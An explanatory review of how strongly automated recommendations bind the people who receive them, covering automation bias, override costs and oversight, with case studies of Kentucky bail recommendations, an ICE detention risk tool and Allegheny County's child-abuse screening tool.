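# Why people follow automated recommendations: the role of purpose, system design and workplace incentives

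## What makes an automated output binding

Prescriptive force is how strongly an automated output binds the person who receives it in practice. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices, insurers and software firms all use computer systems that score, advise or act. Many leave a person formally in charge of the result, but how much that person decides varies widely. A navigation app that proposes a route to someone driving home has almost no prescriptive force, since the driver can turn off at any junction and nobody will ask why. For a delivery driver whose employer compares each trip with the proposed route and demands a reason for every difference, the same app's proposal is close to an order, because the employer has made it harder to ignore.

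### From a prediction to full automation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Albright (2025), describes four decision settings, ordered from least to most reliant on algorithms. In the first, people decide with no algorithmic information. In the second they see a prediction, in the third they also see a recommendation, and in the fourth an algorithm-based rule dictates the outcome. Two more steps fit between a recommendation and a rule. A default takes effect unless someone changes it, and a hard stop blocks an action so that the user cannot simply click past a warning. A single job application can illustrate all six steps.

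| Step | What the recruiter meets | If the recruiter does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The application alone | The application waits |
| Prediction | An estimate: 30% chance that the applicant stays two years | The application waits |
| Recommendation | The word "reject" beside the estimate | The application waits |
| Default | A rejection letter due to go out on Friday | The letter goes out |
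| Hard stop | An offer button that stays locked for applicants under a cut-off | No offer goes out |
| Full automation | Nothing; the system answers the applicant directly | The letter goes out |

To turn a prediction into a recommended action, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a step that is easy to overlook. Albright calls this a normative mapping and points out that many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. One firm may turn down every applicant below 40% and another only those below 20%, so the recommendation for an applicant at 30% would be to reject at the first firm and accept at the second.

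US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed "release" from the options that its detention risk tool could recommend. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* uses this change to argue that a design setting can work as a binding rule whatever its formal status. Release rates fell by half afterwards, according to a study by Hausman that Albright discusses. However, ICE altered the tool's predictions at the same time, so the study cannot show how much of the fall came from removing the option.

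Engineers drew up scales like this long before machine learning became common. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who performs the whole task to a computer that acts alone. Around the middle of the scale, the computer's output changes from a recommendation, which it carries out only if the human approves, to a default at the next level, which it carries out unless the human vetoes it in time.

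Feng and colleagues proposed a successor for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf. Their *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these roles in a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, with stricter governance at the higher levels. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem at the approver level. A scale of this sort shows who acts but not the consequences the person would face for acting differently, so a system's place on the scale does not settle its prescriptive force. For example, a default that the user can undo with one keystroke can be less binding than a recommendation that a supervisor audits.

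### Two ways to change a decision

Suppose a doctor is inclined to send a patient home, but a risk tool recommends a further test and the doctor orders it. The tool may have changed the doctor's mind, because its output draws on thousands of earlier patients and is evidence that this one is sicker than he looks. Or the doctor's opinion may not have changed, but sending the patient home is now riskier for the doctor, who would have to explain going against the software's advice if a diagnosis were missed.

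In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) build a formal model in which a recommendation changes both what a person believes and the consequences of deciding against it. Albright compares these two explanations using evidence from Kentucky, where bail judges already had predictions before a new policy added recommendations, and finds an effect that fits the second. Training, or a better explanation of the score, may correct a mistaken belief, but neither does much for a person who approves an output they already know is wrong.

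The penalty for departing from a recommendation can take two forms. In the main version of McLaughlin and Spiess' model, people incur an extra penalty only when a departure turns out badly, as when a judge releases a defendant against advice and the defendant commits a new crime. In a variant, every departure is penalized, whether right or wrong. A person who is certain that an output is wrong will still depart from it in the main version, but may knowingly follow it in the variant. McLaughlin and Spiess find this second prediction less realistic for the judges and doctors they consider, but they note that it fits a designer who imposes the penalty deliberately. An employer who requires a written reason for every override does something similar.

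Some mistakes also draw more blame than others. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer, but is unlikely to be sued over it. If a judge jails someone who would have kept out of trouble, nobody observes the mistake, because the person was in jail. McLaughlin and Spiess infer that decision-makers will often be penalized more for rejecting cautious advice than for rejecting lenient advice, which would make "test" or "detain" more binding than "send home" or "release" even when both come from the same tool. Even without institutional penalties, people may treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel a loss against it more keenly than a gain, as prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, would predict.

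### What it costs to depart

Some of the obstacles to overriding an automated system are physical. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites research on partly self-driving cars in which drivers typically needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver with three seconds to avoid a collision therefore has little chance of using the legal right to steer effectively.

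Procedural requirements can also make an automated output binding. Staff who want to override it may have to type a reason, get a second signature or reopen a case. Each requirement can be sensible by itself, since a record of why staff overrode a system helps the people who have to improve it. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes, a clerk with forty files left has a motive to agree regardless of what the files contain.

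Managers can also discourage staff from overriding an automated output. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support, and counsellors had the formal power to change the category. Some local managers discouraged or forbade counsellors from using this power because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions. The same briefing describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with welfare claims and issued debt notices where they differed. Performance targets rewarded the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The targets discouraged careful checking without any need for a ban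 on overrides, because checking was slow and working slowly counted against employees.

Legal risks include lawsuits and personal liability. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, and the other side can cite a recommendation that the doctor ignored. Following the output can also be risky. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes a no-win position for the person who supervises a largely reliable system. If she wrongly overrides it, she introduces a failure that would not otherwise have happened, and if she follows it when it is wrong, she has missed an error she was there to catch. Meyer borrows Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for this role, because the human absorbs responsibility that would otherwise reach the developer or the organisation, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Meyer adds that researchers still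 know little about how people decide in that position.

### Too much trust and too little

People also misjudge automated outputs when nobody is checking their work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and the experienced readers were susceptible too. Automation bias can also lead a person to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

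Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: people reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. In a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, a single visible error significantly reduced reliance on an algorithm, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which cites that result, found a milder version in a laboratory market. Participants adopted a pricing algorithm at high rates but then overrode many of its recommendations, especially when following them looked expensive.

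Distrust of automated recommendations and overreliance on them can occur in the same workplace, because teams may have had different recent experiences with the system. People trust a system less after they see it make an error, and that trust recovers slowly. After a long run without visible errors, people stop checking. They also rely on an algorithm more when they have to decide quickly, as Snyder and colleagues found in work that *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reviews.

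One person can rely on an algorithm both too much and too little. The same review describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people who blended their own judgement with an algorithm's relied on it too much where their own insight was more valuable, and too little where it was less so. Anyone who gives the output roughly the same weight every time will make both mistakes. Sele and Chugunova, whose work is discussed in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is more troubling for organisations that count on human review. People may also not use the system at all. In a review of clinical decision support that Meyer cites, practitioners used the system in an average of only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

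It helps to reserve the term "automation bias" for errors of judgement. A clerk who sees that the output is wrong but accepts it because an override would spoil the month's figures has not made such an error, though the record will look the same in both cases. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its grading. The EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias. It may be one, but frequent agreement does not establish it. The officers could have reached the same view independently, or they could have disagreed but feared the consequences of releasing a high-risk suspect who then offended again.

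### Reviewers without the power to decide

In the extreme case, which Wagner calls quasi-automation, the human in an otherwise automated system has little real power to change the result. One of his examples is border policing, where police use software to select passengers from booking records and social media data. An EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that officers get much longer to assess the software's selections. He also argues that they will in effect search whomever the software selects, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate it. For this claim he relies on conversations with people who know the field, which is thin support. His other example, social media moderation, rests on more reporting. Badly paid contractors get a few seconds for each image, and another algorithm then checks their answers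 for consistency.

Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. A process is more likely to qualify the less time the operator has for the task and the less qualified they are to do it. Heavy personal liability is another sign, because it suggests that the organisation put the operator there to take the blame. Another is that the operator must adapt to the system, when the system should adapt to the operator. Support that makes the work sustainable, including psychological support for people who view disturbing material, counts against quasi-automation, as does access to all the relevant information. Finally, the operator should have the authority to change the decision and should regularly do so. Wagner's concern is partly legal, since an organisation that adds a person merely to approve the system's output may escape rules written for fully automated decisions.

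Organisations tend to take the operator's authority for granted, and the EDPS includes "that human operators possess the authority to decide" among the flawed assumptions it identifies. An operator who is formally allowed to override a system can still hold back, either for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right or because the calculation is too specialised to challenge with confidence. Loyalty to the employer also plays a part. The briefing reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The participants showed no preference for the fair recommendations and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

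Following Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight. Operators must have a means to intervene in the system, the information to judge its output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit their role. Robodebt shows why intentions matter, because staff could in theory stop a notice but worked under directives that discouraged them from doing so. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and design their oversight accordingly. It offers this as practical guidance, not as a legal interpretation.

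### Agreement and obedience

In his test of agency, Wagner treats very rare disagreement as a sign that the operator has insufficient agency, but an operator with full authority and plenty of time would also rarely disagree with a system that was nearly always right. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether an operator has enough agency. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS concedes that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool, though it also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was.

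Suppose that staff who never saw the output would have matched the system's answer in 85 of 100 cases, and that staff who do see it match the answer in 95. The agreement rate is 95%, but the output changed only 10 decisions. The 15 cases in which staff would have decided otherwise are a better guide to its prescriptive force. The output changed the decision in 10 of those, or two thirds. If unaided staff had matched the system in only 50 cases, the same 95% agreement rate would mean that the output changed 45 of a possible 50 decisions. If they had matched it in 94, it would have changed 1 of a possible 6.

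The arithmetic assumes that an output can only move people towards what it recommends. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) makes this assumption explicit and sorts responses to a recommendation into four types. People may ignore it, comply with it, do the opposite, or change their decision regardless of what it advises. The model leaves out the last two because they are hard to explain unless the system is badly designed or the incentives are perverse. It then describes each decision by what the person would have done without a recommendation and whether they comply when they receive one.

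An ordinary log of decisions contains neither fact. If a few of the staff in the example defy the system, then 10 is only a net figure, and the output might have moved 12 decisions toward its advice and 2 away from it. The 85 cases of natural agreement may also include some obedience, because some of those people might have followed the system even if it had advised the opposite.

Published figures mix measures of agreement with measures of influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one study followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial risk tool, 70% of the time. It also reports that participants in a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. The tasks and the people differ too much for a direct comparison, but a reader who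 mistook the 70%, which measures agreement, for a measure of influence like the 7% would badly overrate the effect of the advice.

To measure an output's influence, an organisation needs decisions made without it for comparison. It can record each person's own decision before showing the output, or withhold the output in a random share of cases. Meyer describes a more abstract method, developed with Douer, that uses information theory to estimate how much of the reduction in uncertainty comes from the person. By that measure, the person's share shrinks rapidly once the system classifies cases better than the person does. Organisations usually deploy a system because it is at least as good as their staff, so one should expect a small human contribution even where nobody puts pressure on the reviewer.

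The 10 moved decisions may or may not have been improvements. Suppose every case has two possible answers, and the system is right in 9 of the 15 disputed cases and wrong in 6. One team follows it in all 9 cases where it is right and in 1 where it is wrong, which improves nine decisions and spoils one. Another team follows it in 4 cases where it is right and in all 6 where it is wrong, which improves four and spoils six. Both teams report 95% agreement. Using a system well means following its correct outputs and overriding its wrong ones, and neither a high agreement rate nor a high override rate is evidence of that.

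People seem to find it hard to use algorithmic advice well. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. The combination performed best in only 16. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone likewise found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in tasks that call for a decision. Design can help, as McLaughlin and Spiess found in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several recommendation algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that its advice would affect people's decisions only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it made better decisions than both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone.

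## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can await trial at home. The decision depends partly on a forecast of whether the defendant would miss court or commit another crime. The judge may set money bail, a sum that the defendant has to post before leaving jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky on drug, gun and traffic charges and spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay bail of $7,500.

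Kentucky has used algorithms to predict defendants' risk since 1976, but it gave judges no recommendations based on those predictions until 2011. When the state added recommendations, it didn't change how it calculated risk. Most places introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Albright therefore used the change in Kentucky to measure the effect of adding recommendations when judges already have predictions.

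### The score and the phone call

From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky scored defendants with a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, a past conviction for escape added 3, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Defendants who could not show that they had lived locally for the past year also got 2 points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. The judge could hear the risk level but not the points behind it, and decided in a few minutes.

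House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The law also made the risk level, previously optional, a compulsory part of the phone call. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but this took almost no time or paperwork because a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

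The recommendation was nevertheless very different from what judges had been doing. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but before the law, judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to match existing practice. It chose scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, not because the risk score required that cutoff.

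### Two theories of why a recommendation works

Albright tests whether the recommendation worked by changing what judges believed or by changing the consequences they faced for a mistake. If it could only change beliefs, the law should have had no effect, because Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level, which determined the recommendation. If it changed the consequences, the legislature would take some of the blame when a judge followed its advice and the defendant then committed a crime. Releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants would then be safer for judges, so they should release more of them and treat high-risk defendants as before.

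Her model assumes that judges worry only about their reputations. A judge who releases someone without money bail makes a visible mistake if that person misses court or commits a crime. A judge who sets money bail avoids this, because even if the defendant pays, leaves jail and reoffends, the strict decision looks justified. Money bail has a cost for the judge only when it keeps the defendant in jail. The judge compares two expected costs: the probability of detention times the cost of detention, and the probability of misconduct times the cost of misconduct. If the first is smaller, the judge sets money bail. Rearranged, the rule is to set money bail when:

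cost of detention ÷ cost of misconduct after release < probability of misconduct ÷ probability of detention

Suppose a judge would lose 1 unit of reputation by detaining the defendant and 4 units if the defendant were released and committed misconduct. The first ratio is 1/4, or 0.25. The judge thinks there is a 15% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance that the defendant could not pay bail and would stay in jail, so the second ratio is 0.15/0.50, or 0.30. Because the second ratio is higher, the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge would lose only 3 units for misconduct, because he could point to the law. The first ratio rises to 1/3, or about 0.33, which is now higher than the second, so the judge releases the defendant without money bail even though his beliefs about the defendant have not changed.

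| | Expected cost of money bail | Expected cost of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | Money bail |
| Recommendation of release | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | Release |

With these numbers, the recommendation changes the judge's decision only for defendants whose chance of misconduct is between 12.5% and about 16.7%. The judge would have released anyone below that range anyway, and still sets money bail for anyone above it.

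Albright also collects anecdotes of officials talking about blame this way. According to a news report she cites, judges in New York routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. Going against cautious advice can increase the blame. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over low bail for a defendant who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

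### What happened after June 2011

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges. Her first method, differences-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over the same period. High-risk cases are the control group because the law made no recommendation about them, and any general shift in judges' attitudes should have affected them too. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about 50% over the starting rate of 31%.

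The share of defendants who avoided money bail rose at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60% for defendants with a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from 18% for those with a score of 13. Judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Without the recommendation, they would have set it in 69 of every 100 such cases, and the law changed about 15 of those decisions. A recommendation can therefore have a large effect even when judges often depart from it.

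The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, looks at cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 were recommended for release. They were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap gives an estimated effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges released 16% of defendants with a score of 14 without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

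Some of the 6.2 percentage points may still be due to the prediction, because the law introduced both the prediction and the recommendation to any judges who had never asked for the risk level while it was optional. Albright estimates how often judges had already used the risk level by looking at the cut-off between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The label shifted decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 afterwards. If the label has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). After this correction, the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, which makes lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in marginal cases.

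For the other check, Albright looks at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge, the less serious class of offence, and had a score of 0. A judge who has just heard that such a defendant has no criminal record learns very little from the label "low risk". Yet the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too, from 66%. New information about the defendants is unlikely to explain the increase.

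### What else could explain the results

Kentucky changed its scoring method in March 2011, which leaves less than three months of comparable decisions before the law. Albright finds no sign that the two groups were already diverging, but a trend would be hard to detect in so short a period, and the estimate of the earlier gap at the high-risk cut-off is noisy. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because it depends on a difference of 2 percentage points that is not statistically significant and because court records do not show what anyone discussed on a particular call.

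House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long and changed much more than bail. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have changed the mix of defendants who reached a judge. Albright removed the affected offences from her data using a list from the Louisville police. Her results could still be wrong if police elsewhere applied the law differently, or if another provision affected low- and moderate-risk cases more than high-risk ones.

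Even if the recommendation caused the whole change, fear of blame may not be the reason. Some judges may have complied because they thought they ought to follow the legislature, and might not have followed the same recommendation from a software company. Others may have disliked having to give a reason. The recommendation could also have given judges new information. They knew that "moderate" was riskier than "low", but the labels did not include probabilities, so a law that recommended releasing moderate-risk defendants may have persuaded some judges that the danger was smaller than they had thought. The result for obviously low-risk defendants counts against the information explanation, but it does not distinguish fear of blame from respect for the law.

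Albright's estimate and explanation of the effect vary between versions of the paper. The abstract of a November 2024 working paper put the effect in marginal cases at 40% and attributed it to "reputational cover". The April 2025 version gives a range of 30 to 40% and refers to reduced liability. An undated abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, gives the same range but refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". That wording fits the evidence better because it also covers judges who disliked giving a reason. Albright's December 2025 CV lists the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

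Older research on sentencing supports the finding that advice affects judges even when they are free to reject it. Bushway, Owens and Piehl, whom Albright cites, studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. They found that errors in either direction affected the sentences judges gave.

### When refusing advice wastes information

People may follow a recommendation despite good reason not to if departing from it has drawbacks for them. McLaughlin and Spiess analyse this problem in a model where the judge and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. The judge hears the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm uses a large database of past defendants, and the best decisions would draw on both sources.

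Suppose that detaining someone who would have behaved well does 1 unit of harm to society, and releasing someone who goes on to offend does 4. Detention is then the better choice when the chance of misconduct is above 20%, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 4). Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and a judge who releases the person anyway will personally suffer 5 more units of harm if that person offends. The judge's cut-off for detention drops to 10%, or 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5).

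A defendant might give a convincing explanation for missing an earlier hearing. After weighing it together with the algorithm's advice, the judge puts the chance of misconduct at 15%. Release is the better decision, but the judge detains him because of the penalty. The explanation should have changed the outcome, but it had no effect. The same happens to every defendant whose chance of misconduct the judge puts between 10% and 20%.

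The same mistake has worse consequences for a judge who made it without the algorithm's backing. The lenient recommendation in Kentucky therefore made release less risky for judges who followed it, while the cautious recommendation in this example makes release riskier for judges who reject it.

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that, under certain technical conditions, an algorithm should give a particular recommendation less often the more judges stand to lose by departing from it. If judges hardly ever dare to refuse a recommendation to detain, it works almost like an order. That does little harm when the algorithm has strong evidence against the defendant, because the judge is unlikely to learn anything in court that would change the right decision. In a borderline case, the judge's own information could easily change it, so an order does much more harm. The designer should therefore have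 the algorithm recommend release in some cases where it would otherwise have recommended detention.

Another possibility is to give no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. The judge can still infer that the case is close, and can decide it without a penalty for disagreeing. McLaughlin and Spiess's later paper on the design of recommendations cites Noti and Chen, who found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice if it sometimes gave none. House Bill 463 also made no recommendation for some defendants, but they were high-risk rather than borderline cases. A judge could release them without contradicting any recommendation.

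This matters only if judges have useful information to add, and many may not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. Most of their overrides were no better than random. For judges like these, discouraging overrides could well prevent more mistakes than it causes.

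The basic model also assumes that judges and the algorithm's designer want the same thing, except that judges face a penalty for disagreeing with the recommendation. In practice, judges may set money bail too often because mistaken releases attract blame and unnecessary detentions go unnoticed. A recommendation that protects them from blame could then improve their decisions. Albright makes a similar argument, and it fits Kentucky, where the legislature wanted less money bail than judges had been setting. Whether this protection helps or harms depends on whether the legislature or the judges had the better view of how much risk to accept.

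### How the effect faded

Albright's data end in June 2013, two years after the law took effect. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept's report on her study (2020), release without money bail initially rose by 13 percentage points. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

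Stevenson also found that even at its most effective, the law only slightly increased the number of people who left jail before trial. A large change in bail decisions could have this small effect because some of the defendants released without paying would otherwise have paid for their release. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased, so a judge who went back to setting money bail was not necessarily acting only out of habit.

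Judges could easily override the recommendation, which probably helped their old habits return. However, overriding was just as easy in 2011, so this cannot explain why judges complied more at first. Protection from blame does not easily explain the change either, because in 2016 judges could still point to the law's recommendation of release. They may have found that it protected them less than they had hoped. Albright cites Angelova and colleagues' finding that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime, which suggests that public anger can outweigh any protection a recommendation offers. Kentucky also stopped using this version of the risk score in mid-2013, so the change of tool may have caused part of the later decline.

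Even when a tool gives the same recommendation for the same score, it can widen racial gaps if judges override lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, summarizes earlier research on bail and notes that decision-makers often set high bail even when the algorithm predicts little risk, particularly when the defendant is Black. Individual judges may treat Black and white defendants differently. A statewide gap would also appear if judges in counties with more Black defendants followed lenient recommendations less often, even if each judge treated defendants of both races alike. Black defendants in those counties would still be less likely to receive the recommended leniency. In Kentucky, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for different trends across regions, so differences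 between places are the more likely source of any gap there.

### Immigration officers

ICE, the US immigration agency, changed its risk tool in the opposite direction. From 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and Hausman found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk. The tool began to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scoring from that of the missing recommendation, so the study is weaker evidence than Albright's about recommendations alone, though it is better evidence of how much an agency can change by editing its software. ICE had in effect adopted a stricter detention policy, and officers largely carried it out through their ordinary use of the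 tool. They became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now gave it far more often.

Even before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges so rarely reject recommendations to detain. In one of the criminal settings he cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of those to release.

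Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain their reluctance. A Kentucky judge could reject a recommendation with two words on the phone, and the decision stood. ICE officers answered to supervisors, who became more likely after June 2017 to overrule releases that went against the tool's advice.

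## Defaults and supervisor approval at a child-abuse hotline

Supervisors also make the final decision at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A call screener takes down an allegation from a teacher, relative or neighbour, looks up the family in county records and recommends to a supervisor whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation when someone alleges abuse, so screeners and supervisors have a choice only in the remaining cases, most of which concern neglect. They can make a serious mistake by leaving a child in danger or by sending an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong.

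Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score to help. According to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS), the tool supports only this decision and uses more than 100 predictive factors, including earlier reports about the family, criminal history and use of public mental health services.

### From a score to a default

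The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score that any child in the report received from either model.

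If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could still decide against an investigation but had to document the reasons. The rule did not use the re-report model's score, so for a child with a foster-care score of 12 and a re-report score of 19, the screen would show a 19 but no label.

This version ran until November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Methodology V2* (2019). Later versions dropped the re-report model, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. DHS also added a default at the low end of the scale, and it has changed the cut-offs over time. Allegheny County DHS described these rules in April 2024:

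| Family | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Do not investigate |
| Any other family | The number | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults, but the high-risk one is more binding. Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to leave a high-risk family alone, but not to investigate a low-risk one (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The labels also don't show how close a family is to the cut-off, so a screener cannot tell a score of 18 from a score of 20.

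Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their conclusions about the family. Families and their lawyers are not allowed to know it either, according to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website. The tool appears to still be in use. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who revised their paper in May 2026, describe its rules in the present tense and call the third version, from 2019, the most recent.

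### When the software showed the wrong score

For about the first year and a half, a glitch caused some database queries to return zero for families that did have a record, so the tool often showed the wrong score. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for a mandatory screen-in. It would have been unethical to introduce such errors deliberately as an experiment on real families.

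De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the glitch to test whether workers followed wrong scores as readily as right ones. They first checked that workers were using the tool. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share that workers investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Workers had changed which families they investigated, although the overall share stayed at around 45%, probably because the county could not afford more investigations.

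Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the software flagged as mandatory, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They also departed from scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others.

"Correct" here means the score the model would have given with the right inputs, which could still be wrong about the child. Investigators' findings are a better test, because they did not know the score. Among the families they investigated in the same 11-to-15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. The workers' extra investigations therefore seem to have been justified.

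*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with almost the same title, repeated the analysis with controls for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. It confirmed that workers avoided many mistakes when the score was too low, but also found a slight tendency towards automation bias when the software displayed a mandatory flag.

The two papers make different comparisons. Workers followed 57% of mistaken flags and 66% of correct ones, so they resisted mistaken flags more often. Measuring how binding a flag is requires comparing flagged families with similar families that had no flag. Suppose workers would have investigated 45 of 100 families without a flag, but investigated 57 of them when they were mistakenly flagged. The flags would have caused 12 unnecessary investigations, even though workers followed them less often than correct flags.

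When Fogliato and colleagues made this second comparison, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a mistaken flag. Those investigations were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, which suggests that some were unnecessary. Neither result met the authors' standard for statistical significance, because mistaken flags were extremely rare, as their count of referrals after the tool's launch shows:

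| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

With only 41 cases, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance. The evidence on missing flags is much stronger, because the software failed to display a flag in 69% of the cases that should have had one. Workers investigated those cases about as often as the ones with a correct flag.

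The flag may still have made a difference, because the glitch did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than others with the same correct score. Their higher risk would have led to more investigations, which could have hidden the effect of the missing flag.

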